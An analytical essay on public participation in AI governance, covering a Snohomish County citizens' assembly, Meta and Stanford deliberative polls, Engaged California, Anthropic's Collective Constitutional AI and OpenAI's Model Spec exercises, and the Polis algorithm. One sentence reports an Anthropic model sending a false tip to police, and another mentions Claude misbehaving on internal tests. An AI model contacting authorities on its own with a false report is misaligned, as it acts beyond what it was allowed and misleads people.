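In 2025, local journalists reported that city staff in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the reporting caught the attention of councillors in Snohomish County, which has about 870,000 residents and lies just north of Seattle, and they backed a civic assembly on how the county itself should use AI. Civic Genius, part of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly over three weekends in May and June 2026, using a fairly typical procedure.

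The organisers first invited far more people than they needed. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that they sent 15,000 letters to people on the voter and tax rolls. They delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. They provided childcare and offered $500 for about 40 hours' work, or about $12.50 an hour. That is less than Washington's minimum wage, but most consultations pay nothing.

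A lottery then narrowed down the people who had replied. The organisers used software called Panel to draw a representative group of 40, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* lists age, gender and place of residence among the selection criteria.

The first weekend began with briefings. Speakers at the assembly included AI specialists from the University of Washington, a law professor, company executives and a former prime minister of Norway. Participants also studied a list of AI tools the county already used, such as number-plate cameras and a program called Cora that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some were annoyed to learn how much the county had decided without them.

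Participants then questioned the experts. One speaker, Al Hleileh, runs Civic Marketplace, a company that works on government purchasing. He recalled people asking whether a system could be wrong about a particular case, not just wrong on average, and what would happen to their data if someone bought the vendor. His company supported Barrett and Greene's article, so his praise for the assembly is not independent, but the questions he recalled are good. The first matters because an average score can hide a system's failures for disabled people.

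No county employees spoke to the assembly, because the county's executive branch kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Nate Nehring, a councillor who had sponsored the project, had recommended sending people from the IT department, and several participants also objected to the staff's absence. The gain in independence doesn't seem worth the loss of information, because the assembly was writing rules for county staff without being able to ask them about the likely effects. Staff could have answered questions in public and left before the discussion.

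Participants worked mostly in pairs and small groups. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes, including one in which a caller with a heart attack tried to get help from an obtuse AI operator. They then stuck draft recommendations on the walls and commented on one another's. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%.

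On the last weekend, participants voted anonymously, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. Thirty-five passed, including recommendations that the county tell residents when they are dealing with AI, have an employee check any algorithmic decision that harms a resident, and create an oversight board that includes community members. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should not use AI unless it is the best solution to a problem.

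A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79% of the vote. If all 29 people at the final weekend voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 80% threshold. A high threshold makes it hard for a council to dismiss a recommendation as the work of one faction, but it also let six people block this one. The organisers softened the effect by listing proposals that got between 50% and 80% as having "broad support" in the final report.

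The organisers also controlled the question, which Arnstein saw in the 1960s as a weakness of consultation. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, complained that the facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix.

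The last step is the official response. The council had agreed in advance to receive the recommendations and respond to them, but not to adopt them. Assembly members presented the report on 8 July, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Councillors said they would consider turning the recommendations into law. Almost four months later, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* advertised an event on the lessons of the assembly. The event description mentions the recommendations and the hours of work, but not any rule that the council had adopted as a result.

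The council paused the development of data centres for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The assembly does not deserve credit for this, because the council acted in June, before it had received the report, and on a subject that the facilitators had treated as a distraction.

### Who ends up in the room

A small group chosen at random will often miss a small community. If a community makes up 2% of the population, a random group of 40 has about a 45% chance of including no one from it (0.98⁴⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% takes a group of about 150. In a county with ten such communities, a random group of 40 would miss four or five of them on average. This is a practical concern in Snohomish County, which includes three federally recognised Native American tribes, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County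 Civic Assembly*.

Organisers usually respond by adjusting the lottery. Suppose half of a county's adults have degrees, but 300 of the 400 people who volunteer do. The organisers could give 20 of the 40 seats to graduates and 20 to everyone else. The assembly would then match the county on education, but each graduate who volunteered would have a one in 15 chance of a seat, and each non-graduate a one in five chance. Equal chances are much of what makes a lottery seem fair, so each adjustment gives up some of that fairness for a better match. Matching on many traits at once is harder, because there may be no volunteer with the right combination.

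Reserving one seat for the 2% community would guarantee that someone from it attends, and one seat in 40 is close to its fair share. But that person would have to represent the whole community alone, including members who disagree with her. Reserving four seats would allow for disagreement but give the community five times its share. The organisers would also have to decide which communities qualify. It might work better to hold a separate discussion within the community and send its conclusions to the main assembly, though this would cost more.

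Neither method corrects for people's willingness to take part. Barrett and Greene put the best response rates abroad at about 15%. Someone who ignores the invitation because she distrusts the county or works every weekend may think differently from a neighbour of the same age and education who accepts.

People also drop out. New America says 40 residents deliberated over three weekends, but according to Barrett and Greene, 32 turned up on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions. The smaller figure also fits New America's total of more than 1,000 hours of work, since 29 people at 40 hours each would make 1,160. More than a quarter of those selected were therefore missing at the end. If they were mostly carers or shift workers, the final group was less representative than the one the software had selected. In a random group of 29, the chance of including no one from a community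 that makes up 2% of the population rises to 56%.

### Measuring changes of mind

The Snohomish participants told journalists they had come to understand one another better. Hillary Moralez, who had arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all, came to see its value for translation. These accounts are believable, but a deliberative poll gives firmer evidence of how discussion changes opinions. The method belongs to Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has used it in a series of forums on AI with Meta, the owner of Facebook.

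*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these discussions with published results, held over a weekend in October 2023. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which would answer the surveys without joining a discussion. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 people in the control group completed the second survey.

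Participants read or watched briefing materials with arguments for and against a list of proposals about chatbots. They met in small groups by video and agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and stepped in when someone was rude. Unlike some newer AI mediators, it did not write the groups' conclusions.

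One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service without telling them. The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column is the participants' change in support minus the control group's.

| Country | Participants, before and after | Control group, before and after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08, 4.02 | 5.75, 5.85 | −1.15 |
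| Germany | 4.14, 3.23 | 4.43, 3.98 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04, 4.34 | 5.07, 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11, 4.15 | 5.14, 4.77 | −0.60 |

Support among American participants fell by almost a point, but it also fell by more than a third of a point in the American control group, who had not held discussions. Without a control group, the organisers would have credited the discussion with the whole change. The difference in Germany was too small to rule out chance.

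Most opinions moved less than this. The analysis compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each of the four countries. Thirty of these 144 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had 11 of the 30, while the United States had only four, about two more than expected by chance. Discussion evidently changed some views, but few by much, and hardly any in the United States.

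Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are also a useful result, because people kept them after hearing the other side. This is reasonable, since an official can rely more on a view people still hold after two days of argument than on one from a quick poll. But if both changed and unchanged opinions count in favour of the method, we can't use opinion shifts to judge whether a discussion went well.

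They also describe the participants as "highly representative" of the four countries, which is doubtful. Participants came from YouGov's panels, which people choose to join, and only 9.4% of those interviewed took part. Of the American participants, 59.5% had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while a Pew survey in July 2023 found that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The forum's question covered other chatbots too, but that can't explain most of the gap. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, which doesn't correct for an unusual interest in AI.

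The control group was not a perfect match either. About 39% of the people invited attended, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey, so the comparison is partly between people willing to attend for a weekend and people willing to complete a survey. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the discussions began.

In every country, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was four to nine percentage points higher after the forum than before it. Meta benefits from such a result, though an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which is some protection against bias. The comparison with the control group covered the proposals but not this question, so the rise may have come from the discussion, from trying a chatbot for the first time, or from news that everyone saw.

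Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the exercise as public feedback to complement the advice of experts and others. This is consultation, since Meta kept every decision. The participants discussed whether chatbots should be humanlike, give offensive answers or have romantic relationships with users, but not whether Meta should release a particular model. But Meta has kept using the method. A forum in October 2024 was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025). Another in 2025 was about AI wearables and had 319 participants, all in the United States (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

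### The People's Panel on AI

While governments and companies met for a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, about a dozen members of the British public took part in a People's Panel on AI. The campaign group Connected by Data organised the panel, partly in response to the summit's narrow guest list. The panel spent four days learning about AI and discussing what the country should do about it.

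Helena Hollis, a researcher at Connected by Data, explained the choice of question in Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*. Asking what AI can do tends to attract people who know about AI, while anyone can say what sort of life they want and how AI might help. Margaret Colling, a panel member, had never expected to hold "any cohesive opinions on such technically advanced subject matter", but found by the end that she had a lot to say.

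Hollis called the panel effective, and its members wanted more people to have the same chance. These judgements from people who were closely involved are decent evidence that the panel worked for its members, but not that it affected policy. A few months later, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said she knew of no consultation process that gave the public a meaningful say on subjects such as AI. The panel had clearly not become a regular channel to the government.

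Its size was another limit, because a random group of 12 has an almost 80% chance of including nobody from a community that makes up 2% of the population. A group that small can show that ordinary people are able to discuss AI, but not what the public as a whole would conclude.

### Engaged California

California's government tried to combine an open call for views with smaller discussions. In May 2026, it invited every resident to say how AI was affecting their work and the economy, and what the state should do about it. The questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). Live online discussions followed in the summer, among smaller groups meant to reflect the state's workforce (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*).

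The programme had run two pilots, one for people affected by the Los Angeles fires and one for state employees. The employees' pilot drew more than 1,450 people. The statewide exercise drew just over 2,700, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*, or about seven per 100,000 in a population of about 39 million. Canada's consultation the previous autumn drew about 30 per 100,000. The California total combines surveys and live discussions, so it doesn't show how many people deliberated with others.

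Jeffery Marino, who directs the state office in charge, told Government Technology that the quality of the findings would depend on the state's efforts to tell people they could take part. California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* explains that the lottery drew only on people who had answered the questionnaire and asked to join a discussion. Anyone who never heard about the website therefore had no chance of selection. California's approach is cheaper than Snohomish County's, but Snohomish County's letters could reach people who had never thought about AI policy.

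The state published its report on 13 October. Three themes had the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The state had asked about jobs, but much of the response was about safety. When people can answer in their own words, they can raise subjects that officials didn't ask about.

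The participants also had an unusually firm promise that the state would use their findings. In an executive order on 21 May, Governor Gavin Newsom told state departments to "incorporate, to the extent practicable, the findings" of the exercise. This is stronger than an offer to consider comments, though "to the extent practicable" leaves officials a lot of discretion. Newsom issued the order before anyone knew the findings, so his commitment didn't depend on whether he liked them.

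An effect on California's rules for frontier AI is harder to find. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) announced an order on AI safety on 18 September, almost a month before the public report appeared. That order led to recommendations in November for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous systems in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) credits four experts and the state's emergency services office with advising on the recommendations.

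The recommendations fit what the public had asked for, particularly on accountability and safe use. Officials had been able to read the questionnaire answers since July, so the public may have had some influence. But dozens of recent incidents involving AI models had given the governor a reason to act anyway, and the experts would probably have proposed much the same measures without the public's help.

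### Cost, time and technical depth

| Exercise | Participants | Time for each person | Main subject | Official commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 | A weekend | How chatbots behave | Treat the results as feedback |
| People's Panel, 2023 | About 12 | Four days | AI in everyday life | None from government |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 at the end | About 40 hours | AI in county services | Receive and respond |
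| Engaged California, 2026 | Over 2,700 | A questionnaire, plus live discussion for some | AI, jobs and the economy | Use the findings where practicable |

Paying the participants is probably a small part of the cost of an assembly. Paying $500 to each of the 29 people who finished the Snohomish County assembly would have cost $14,500. The organisers also had to pay for childcare, thousands of letters and months of staff time, and five foundations supported the project. A county without such donors might not be able to run a similar assembly. An online forum saves money on rooms and moderators. With ten people to a group, Meta's forum would have needed about 150 human moderators.

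Assemblies are slow. Nearly a year passed between the Snohomish council's resolution and the final report, while the county kept using AI. California took five months from opening its questionnaire to publishing its findings. Those timetables could suit a law or an annual review of a company's safety rules, but not a decision about releasing a model that is ready now.

The participants coped well with technical questions when the consequences were familiar. In Snohomish County, for example, they argued over whether to set an error limit of 5% or 15%. Neither limit suits every system, since a 5% error rate might be tolerable in a tool that sorts emails and disastrous in one that handles emergency calls. In its final recommendations, the assembly sensibly asked the county to classify systems by risk and to base the frequency of audits on that classification.

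An assembly on severe risks from advanced models would face a harder version of this task. Participants would have to choose between experts' estimates, because nobody can count how often a new model causes a catastrophe in the way an auditor can count the mistakes made by a county's software. None of these four exercises tested whether participants could do this, and they mostly dealt with public services, jobs and how chatbots should behave. Landemore and Tang's proposal for a global assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI would therefore go well beyond the available evidence.

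Recommendations are easiest to adopt when the authority that receives them also controls the subject. Snohomish's council can write a rule about the county's own emails without outside approval, and residents can check whether it did. California can regulate companies but faces lobbying and possible conflict with federal policy. The People's Panel had no authority waiting to receive its conclusions.

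### Linking local assemblies to the United Nations

Local assemblies have little influence over AI systems that companies build elsewhere. The Citizens' Track, a campaign that published its plans in July 2026, wants to connect local assemblies to international talks, particularly the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Communities would hold their own discussions, and organisers would bring the results to diplomats at the talks.

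Public discussions can influence global AI talks only if the people running the talks make room for the results. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper by Davies and three colleagues, calls these openings "docking points", where leaders would hear, consider and engage with evidence from the discussions. It also recommends that funders pay for community assemblies and for the organisations that would link them to the talks. The paper draws on climate negotiations and on a collection of AI cases from every continent. Those cases suggest that such discussions are feasible in many places, but a campaign's collection will tend to favour the ones that worked.

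The campaign is still at an early stage. According to Citizens' Track on AI, it held workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and groups from India and Uganda, so its support extends beyond rich countries.

Combining the results will be difficult. Snohomish County's views on disclosing AI in emails would be little use to a diplomat negotiating over frontier models. A shared toolkit could make the results easier to compare by giving every assembly some of the same questions, but communities would then have less freedom to discuss what worries them most. Even if every assembly chose its members by a perfect lottery, the communities would be self-selected, because only places with an enthusiastic organiser and a willing funder would hold assemblies.

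A docking point would give assemblies access and a voice at the second Dialogue but no vote, since only governments will negotiate there. An assembly may therefore have the best chance of changing what governments agree if it persuades its own government beforehand, because a delegation, unlike the assembly, can propose wording.

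## Public input into how AI systems are built

An AI company can act on public input without waiting for a government, because its staff write the rules its models learn to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public to help with those rules. They have also published enough about their methods for outsiders to trace much of the process by which a participant's opinion reaches a model.

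### From statements to a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which the company writes a list of principles, or constitution, and the model learns to prefer answers that fit those principles. In 2023, Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

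A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match them on race. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would do little harm because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, but AI will also affect the 42% who had not.

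Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Staff supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Staff then cut the list to 275 by removing statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant. For example, they judged "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. Whether a model should contact the authorities has since become a practical question, because in 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

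Staff then chose the most widely supported statements. Polis had sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Staff scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and the lowest score among the chosen statements was about 0.72. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and be chosen. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed, overall support would still be about 86%, but the statement would score 0.67 and be left out.

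Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off was fairly arbitrary. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so staff worked down the ranking until they had 95 from the public. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for training. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds the experiment promising but calls it "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring method partly addresses this criticism, because the larger group could not get a statement adopted on its own. But it does not protect a minority spread across both groups, such as wheelchair users, who depend on other people to vote for what they need. In this experiment, other people did, and the public's constitution included a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with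 disabilities.

### What changed in the model

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. To find out whether these differences mattered, Anthropic trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
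|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two ratings work like chess ratings and come from people who compared the models' answers side by side. A gap of 22 points means people would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the last measure harmlessness in their text but "harmfulness" in their table, which would reverse its meaning. If the text is right, the public's constitution made the model very slightly less safe by this measure, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

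The clearest improvement was on a test of social stereotypes, where the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principle on accessibility.

In a test of political opinions, the model with the public's constitution matched the views of Americans slightly less well across the whole political spectrum, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for impartiality, and an impartial model will not express many of the opinions that people hold. Comparing a model's opinions with survey answers is therefore a poor way to check whether it follows people's wishes.

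Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether either model obeyed its constitution, so they could only look for differences between the models in the expected direction. For instance, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

Both were research models, but Anthropic also adopted a principle on disability rights from the experiment for Claude 3, released in March 2024. Public input can therefore be traced to a product in this case, though staff decided which of the public's ideas to use.

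Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list "several Claude models" among the authors and thank external reviewers. Anthropic had asked people from various fields and traditions for feedback on the document. They may well have given better advice than a random sample of the public would have, but they could not speak for the public as such a sample could.

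### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It began working on public input in May 2023 with a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to test methods. One project, described in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to sensitive requests, such as a request for advice about abortion. It combined their answers into a "moral graph" of the values they considered wisest. In January 2024, according to OODAloop, OpenAI set up a team to build public input into its products.

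In the team's largest published exercise, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several invented requests on contentious subjects. A third of them were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They explained their choices but did not read the Model Spec. An OpenAI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time.

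This is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. The model that did the ranking had already learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Staff also chose the requests, and different requests might have produced more disagreement.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into proposed changes, one led by a researcher and the other fully automated. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally.

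OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives an example of each outcome:

- OpenAI **adopted** a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns.
- It **refused** to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
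- It **deferred** allowing erotica for consenting adults, which many participants also supported, until it had done more work on safeguards.

The Spec already allowed general political persuasion, and OpenAI already intended to allow erotica, so the proposal it refused was the only one of the three that clearly went against the company's position.

The refusal was probably right. One tailored message may do little harm, but millions could distort an election. Participants had no chance to consider this, because they judged each answer separately and nobody put the argument to them. In a forum like Meta's, they could have heard it and might have changed their minds. OpenAI also did not check with participants that its final proposals reflected what they meant.

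### Exercises in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers reused the same participants' answers in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which compiled about 15,000 criteria for judging responses to 986 requests. In one request, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn about the legal risks and to challenge the stereotype behind the question.

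The researchers tested some of the criteria on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The scores are therefore a rough guide to what an individual will like, but they matched the combined ranking of all participants about 75% of the time.

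CoVal also has a short version, with at most four compatible criteria for each request. It is easier to use but favours dominant views, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. The full version keeps minority views, but only the person who wrote a new criterion could rate it. Anthropic's participants, by contrast, had used Polis to vote on one another's ideas. CoVal gave researchers a public dataset and a way to score models, but it gave participants no new influence over the Model Spec.

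OpenAI staff still control the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final version. It credits public feedback with many changes since 2024, but that feedback includes feedback forms and published criticism as well as organised exercises.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, from May 2026, describes meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, researchers who study neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a reminder of its ethical commitments.

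Claude often used the tool just before taking a consequential action, and it misbehaved much less on several internal tests. Anthropic did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. Even so, outsiders with no background in machine learning may have contributed to AI safety in the narrow sense. But they were specialists the company had invited, and they supplied an idea for an experiment rather than a judgement about which risks the public should bear.

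### When developers ask, and whom

Exercises that large companies choose to publish are a poor guide to ordinary practice. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 people, nine of whom worked at AI companies. Most could name ways to involve the public but had little experience using them. They most often mentioned asking outsiders, usually specialists, about a product's design or ease of use.

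The interviewees described several obstacles to involving the public. It was expensive, and often no one in the company was responsible for it. Publishing the methods could reveal something competitors might use. General-purpose models made the task harder because nobody could say exactly whom they would affect. One interviewee had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

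Groves and colleagues found that participants had no decision-making power. Most interviewees were already interested in public participation, so other companies may have been doing even less. But the interviews ended in January 2023, before the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared advice on involving stakeholders with practice. It examined 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, and 26 of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders as a way to rebalance decision-making power. Of 130 AI practitioners who answered a survey, only 11% gave a similar reason for involving them, while 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs.

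The people with the weakest commercial ties to a product were the least likely to be involved in developing it. About 28% of practitioners said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. For affected people who were not users, the figures were 32% and 11%.

Kallina and colleagues also interviewed ten of the practitioners. Eight said most outside involvement happened late, once there was something to show people. None had worked out a system's purpose with its users or other people it would affect. One felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", much like the person Groves and colleagues interviewed. Most of the survey's respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the industry. Still, the two studies describe very similar habits.

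Academic projects that set out to be participatory do somewhat better. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviews 80 papers that report using participatory methods. Participants influenced the user interface in every project, but helped shape the system's scope and purpose in only eight. Eight projects also let them influence the model itself, for instance by choosing the threshold at which it classifies a case. Three projects involved community members throughout, and none let participants decide that AI was the wrong solution.

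A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites what appears to be the same review. The post adds that even good projects often stop involving people at launch, when control returns to whoever built or commissioned the system.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is more encouraging. This atlas of 131 participatory AI projects records the stages at which people took part, and a project can appear at more than one stage.

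| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Collecting data | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

Most of these projects involved people at the start, whereas companies tend to involve them late. The difference is largely due to how Mushkani chose the projects. The atlas includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and it concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and nearly half of the projects were in North America or Europe.

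The atlas can't show how often developers share decisions, because it leaves out projects in which participants had no influence. It classes only three projects as "co-governance", but another 39 as community-led, which may give people even more control. The review of 80 papers is a better guide to how rarely participants share in decisions, though it covers published research and not ordinary company products. In all these sources, people seldom take part while developers are building the model itself. Anthropic's 2023 experiment was unusual because the public's words went directly into training.

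### Who keeps the decision

Critics object that companies choose the questions and make the final decisions. *The urban right to AI* argues that this reflects an imbalance of power, in which experts define the problem, choose how to measure success and control later updates. OpenAI's 2025 exercise closely fits this description, since its staff chose the requests, produced the possible answers, oversaw the proposals and decided which to adopt.

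Participants in Anthropic's experiment had more freedom because they wrote their own statements, but the question was still how a chatbot should behave. Neither company asked how large a risk of cyberattacks would justify withholding a model like Astra, or who should bear that risk.

The best argument for working with a company is that it gets results fastest. Anthropic ran its exercise in 2023 and had trained a model on the public's principles before the end of that year. It didn't need a legislature to agree, and a law would be a clumsy way to settle how a chatbot should discuss the moon landing. Snohomish County's assembly was more independent, but months after its report, the county had not announced a rule based on it.

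This is a good argument for consulting the public on a model's everyday behaviour, where a company can easily correct mistakes. It is less convincing for decisions about severe risks, where a company may have to give up revenue or a lead over its rivals. Companies adopt public input quickly when it matches what they already wanted, as with OpenAI's clarification on political content. Such cases can't show whether a company would accept advice that went against its commercial interests.

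Companies could make public input exercises more informative by publishing their own plans first. If OpenAI had published the changes it expected to make to the Model Spec, readers could have compared them with the changes it made after hearing from the public. OpenAI would still have decided what to change, but it could less easily have presented an existing plan as a response to public input.

### What a binding arrangement would need

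A binding arrangement has to specify which decision participants control. People can check whether a company has kept a promise to let a panel set the default rules on political content, but a promise to let the public "shape AI" is too vague to commit the company to anything. The company might reasonably exclude some matters from the panel's control, as long as it says so at the start.

The arrangement also needs a way to settle disagreements. For instance, the panel's decision could take effect after 90 days unless an independent safety body blocked it. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have argued against tailored political content, but it would have had to persuade someone outside the company.

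Badly chosen conditions can make a binding promise worthless. In 2009, Facebook promised to follow the result of user votes on its policies if at least 30% of users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result would have needed some 300 million voters, and the company adopted the changes. A panel chosen by lottery avoids this problem because its authority does not depend on turnout.

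Someone must also be able to check whether the model follows the panel's decision. Huang and colleagues had no direct test of this, so a company could have adopted a public principle in good faith without knowing whether training had made the model follow it. OpenAI has since published tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Model Spec. A panel would need similar tests for its own rules, run by an evaluator it trusts and repeated whenever the model changed.

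That requires money for as long as the system is in use. The post on the OECD site describes a crisis-reporting system under development in Malawi, in which community councils are meant to oversee data, updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget would allow. The writer, who works on the project, calls it an early experiment and wants funders to treat these costs as part of running the system. A large company could cover them more easily, but a panel could hardly be independent if the company could cancel the panel's budget after an unwelcome decision.

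Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic should not yet make its constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and the document is at best a second draft. This is a good reason not to fix the rules for years, but a weaker reason for the company to keep sole power over them, since a standing panel could meet every few months and approve amendments as the technology changed.

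A company can usually drop a voluntary commitment, so a lasting arrangement would probably need to be backed by law or by a company charter that executives cannot easily rewrite. Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulation to encourage participation, and two suggested learning from how the United States involves patients in approving medical devices. One interviewee warned that companies would look for ways around the rules. If a law only required AI companies to "involve stakeholders", many could easily comply with the product tests they already run late in development.

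## Software that gathers and combines many opinions

Anthropic's 2023 experiment used Polis, one of several programs designed for discussions too large for everyone to hear everyone else. A citizens' assembly of 40 people can debate in one room, but when thousands take part, someone has to choose which opinions each person sees and which reach decision-makers. Organisers increasingly leave that choice to software.

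### How Polis sorts people into groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method behind the Polis program, which dates from 2012. Its best-known use was in Taiwan, where people debated rules for Uber. Organisers write some opening statements, and each participant sees one at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can't reply to one another, but they can add short statements for others to vote on.

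The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It generally leaves out people who voted fewer than seven times. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike sit close together. Finally, it divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and clearly separated.

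To find common ground, Polis multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement, the measure that Anthropic's staff used. If *A* is the number of people in a group who agreed and *N* is the number in that group who voted on the statement, the score for two groups is:

(*A*₁ + 1)/(*N*₁ + 2) × (*A*₂ + 1)/(*N*₂ + 2)

Each further group contributes another fraction. The extra 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting for too much. If only three members of a group have voted and all agreed, the estimate is 4/5 instead of 100%. With no votes, it is 1/2.

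### What the formula rewards

Suppose 1,000 people fall into groups of 800 and 200, and all of them vote on two statements. The table leaves out the extra 1 and 2 because they hardly matter with groups this large.

| | Group of 800 | Group of 200 | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% agree | 20% agree | 76% agree | 0.18 |
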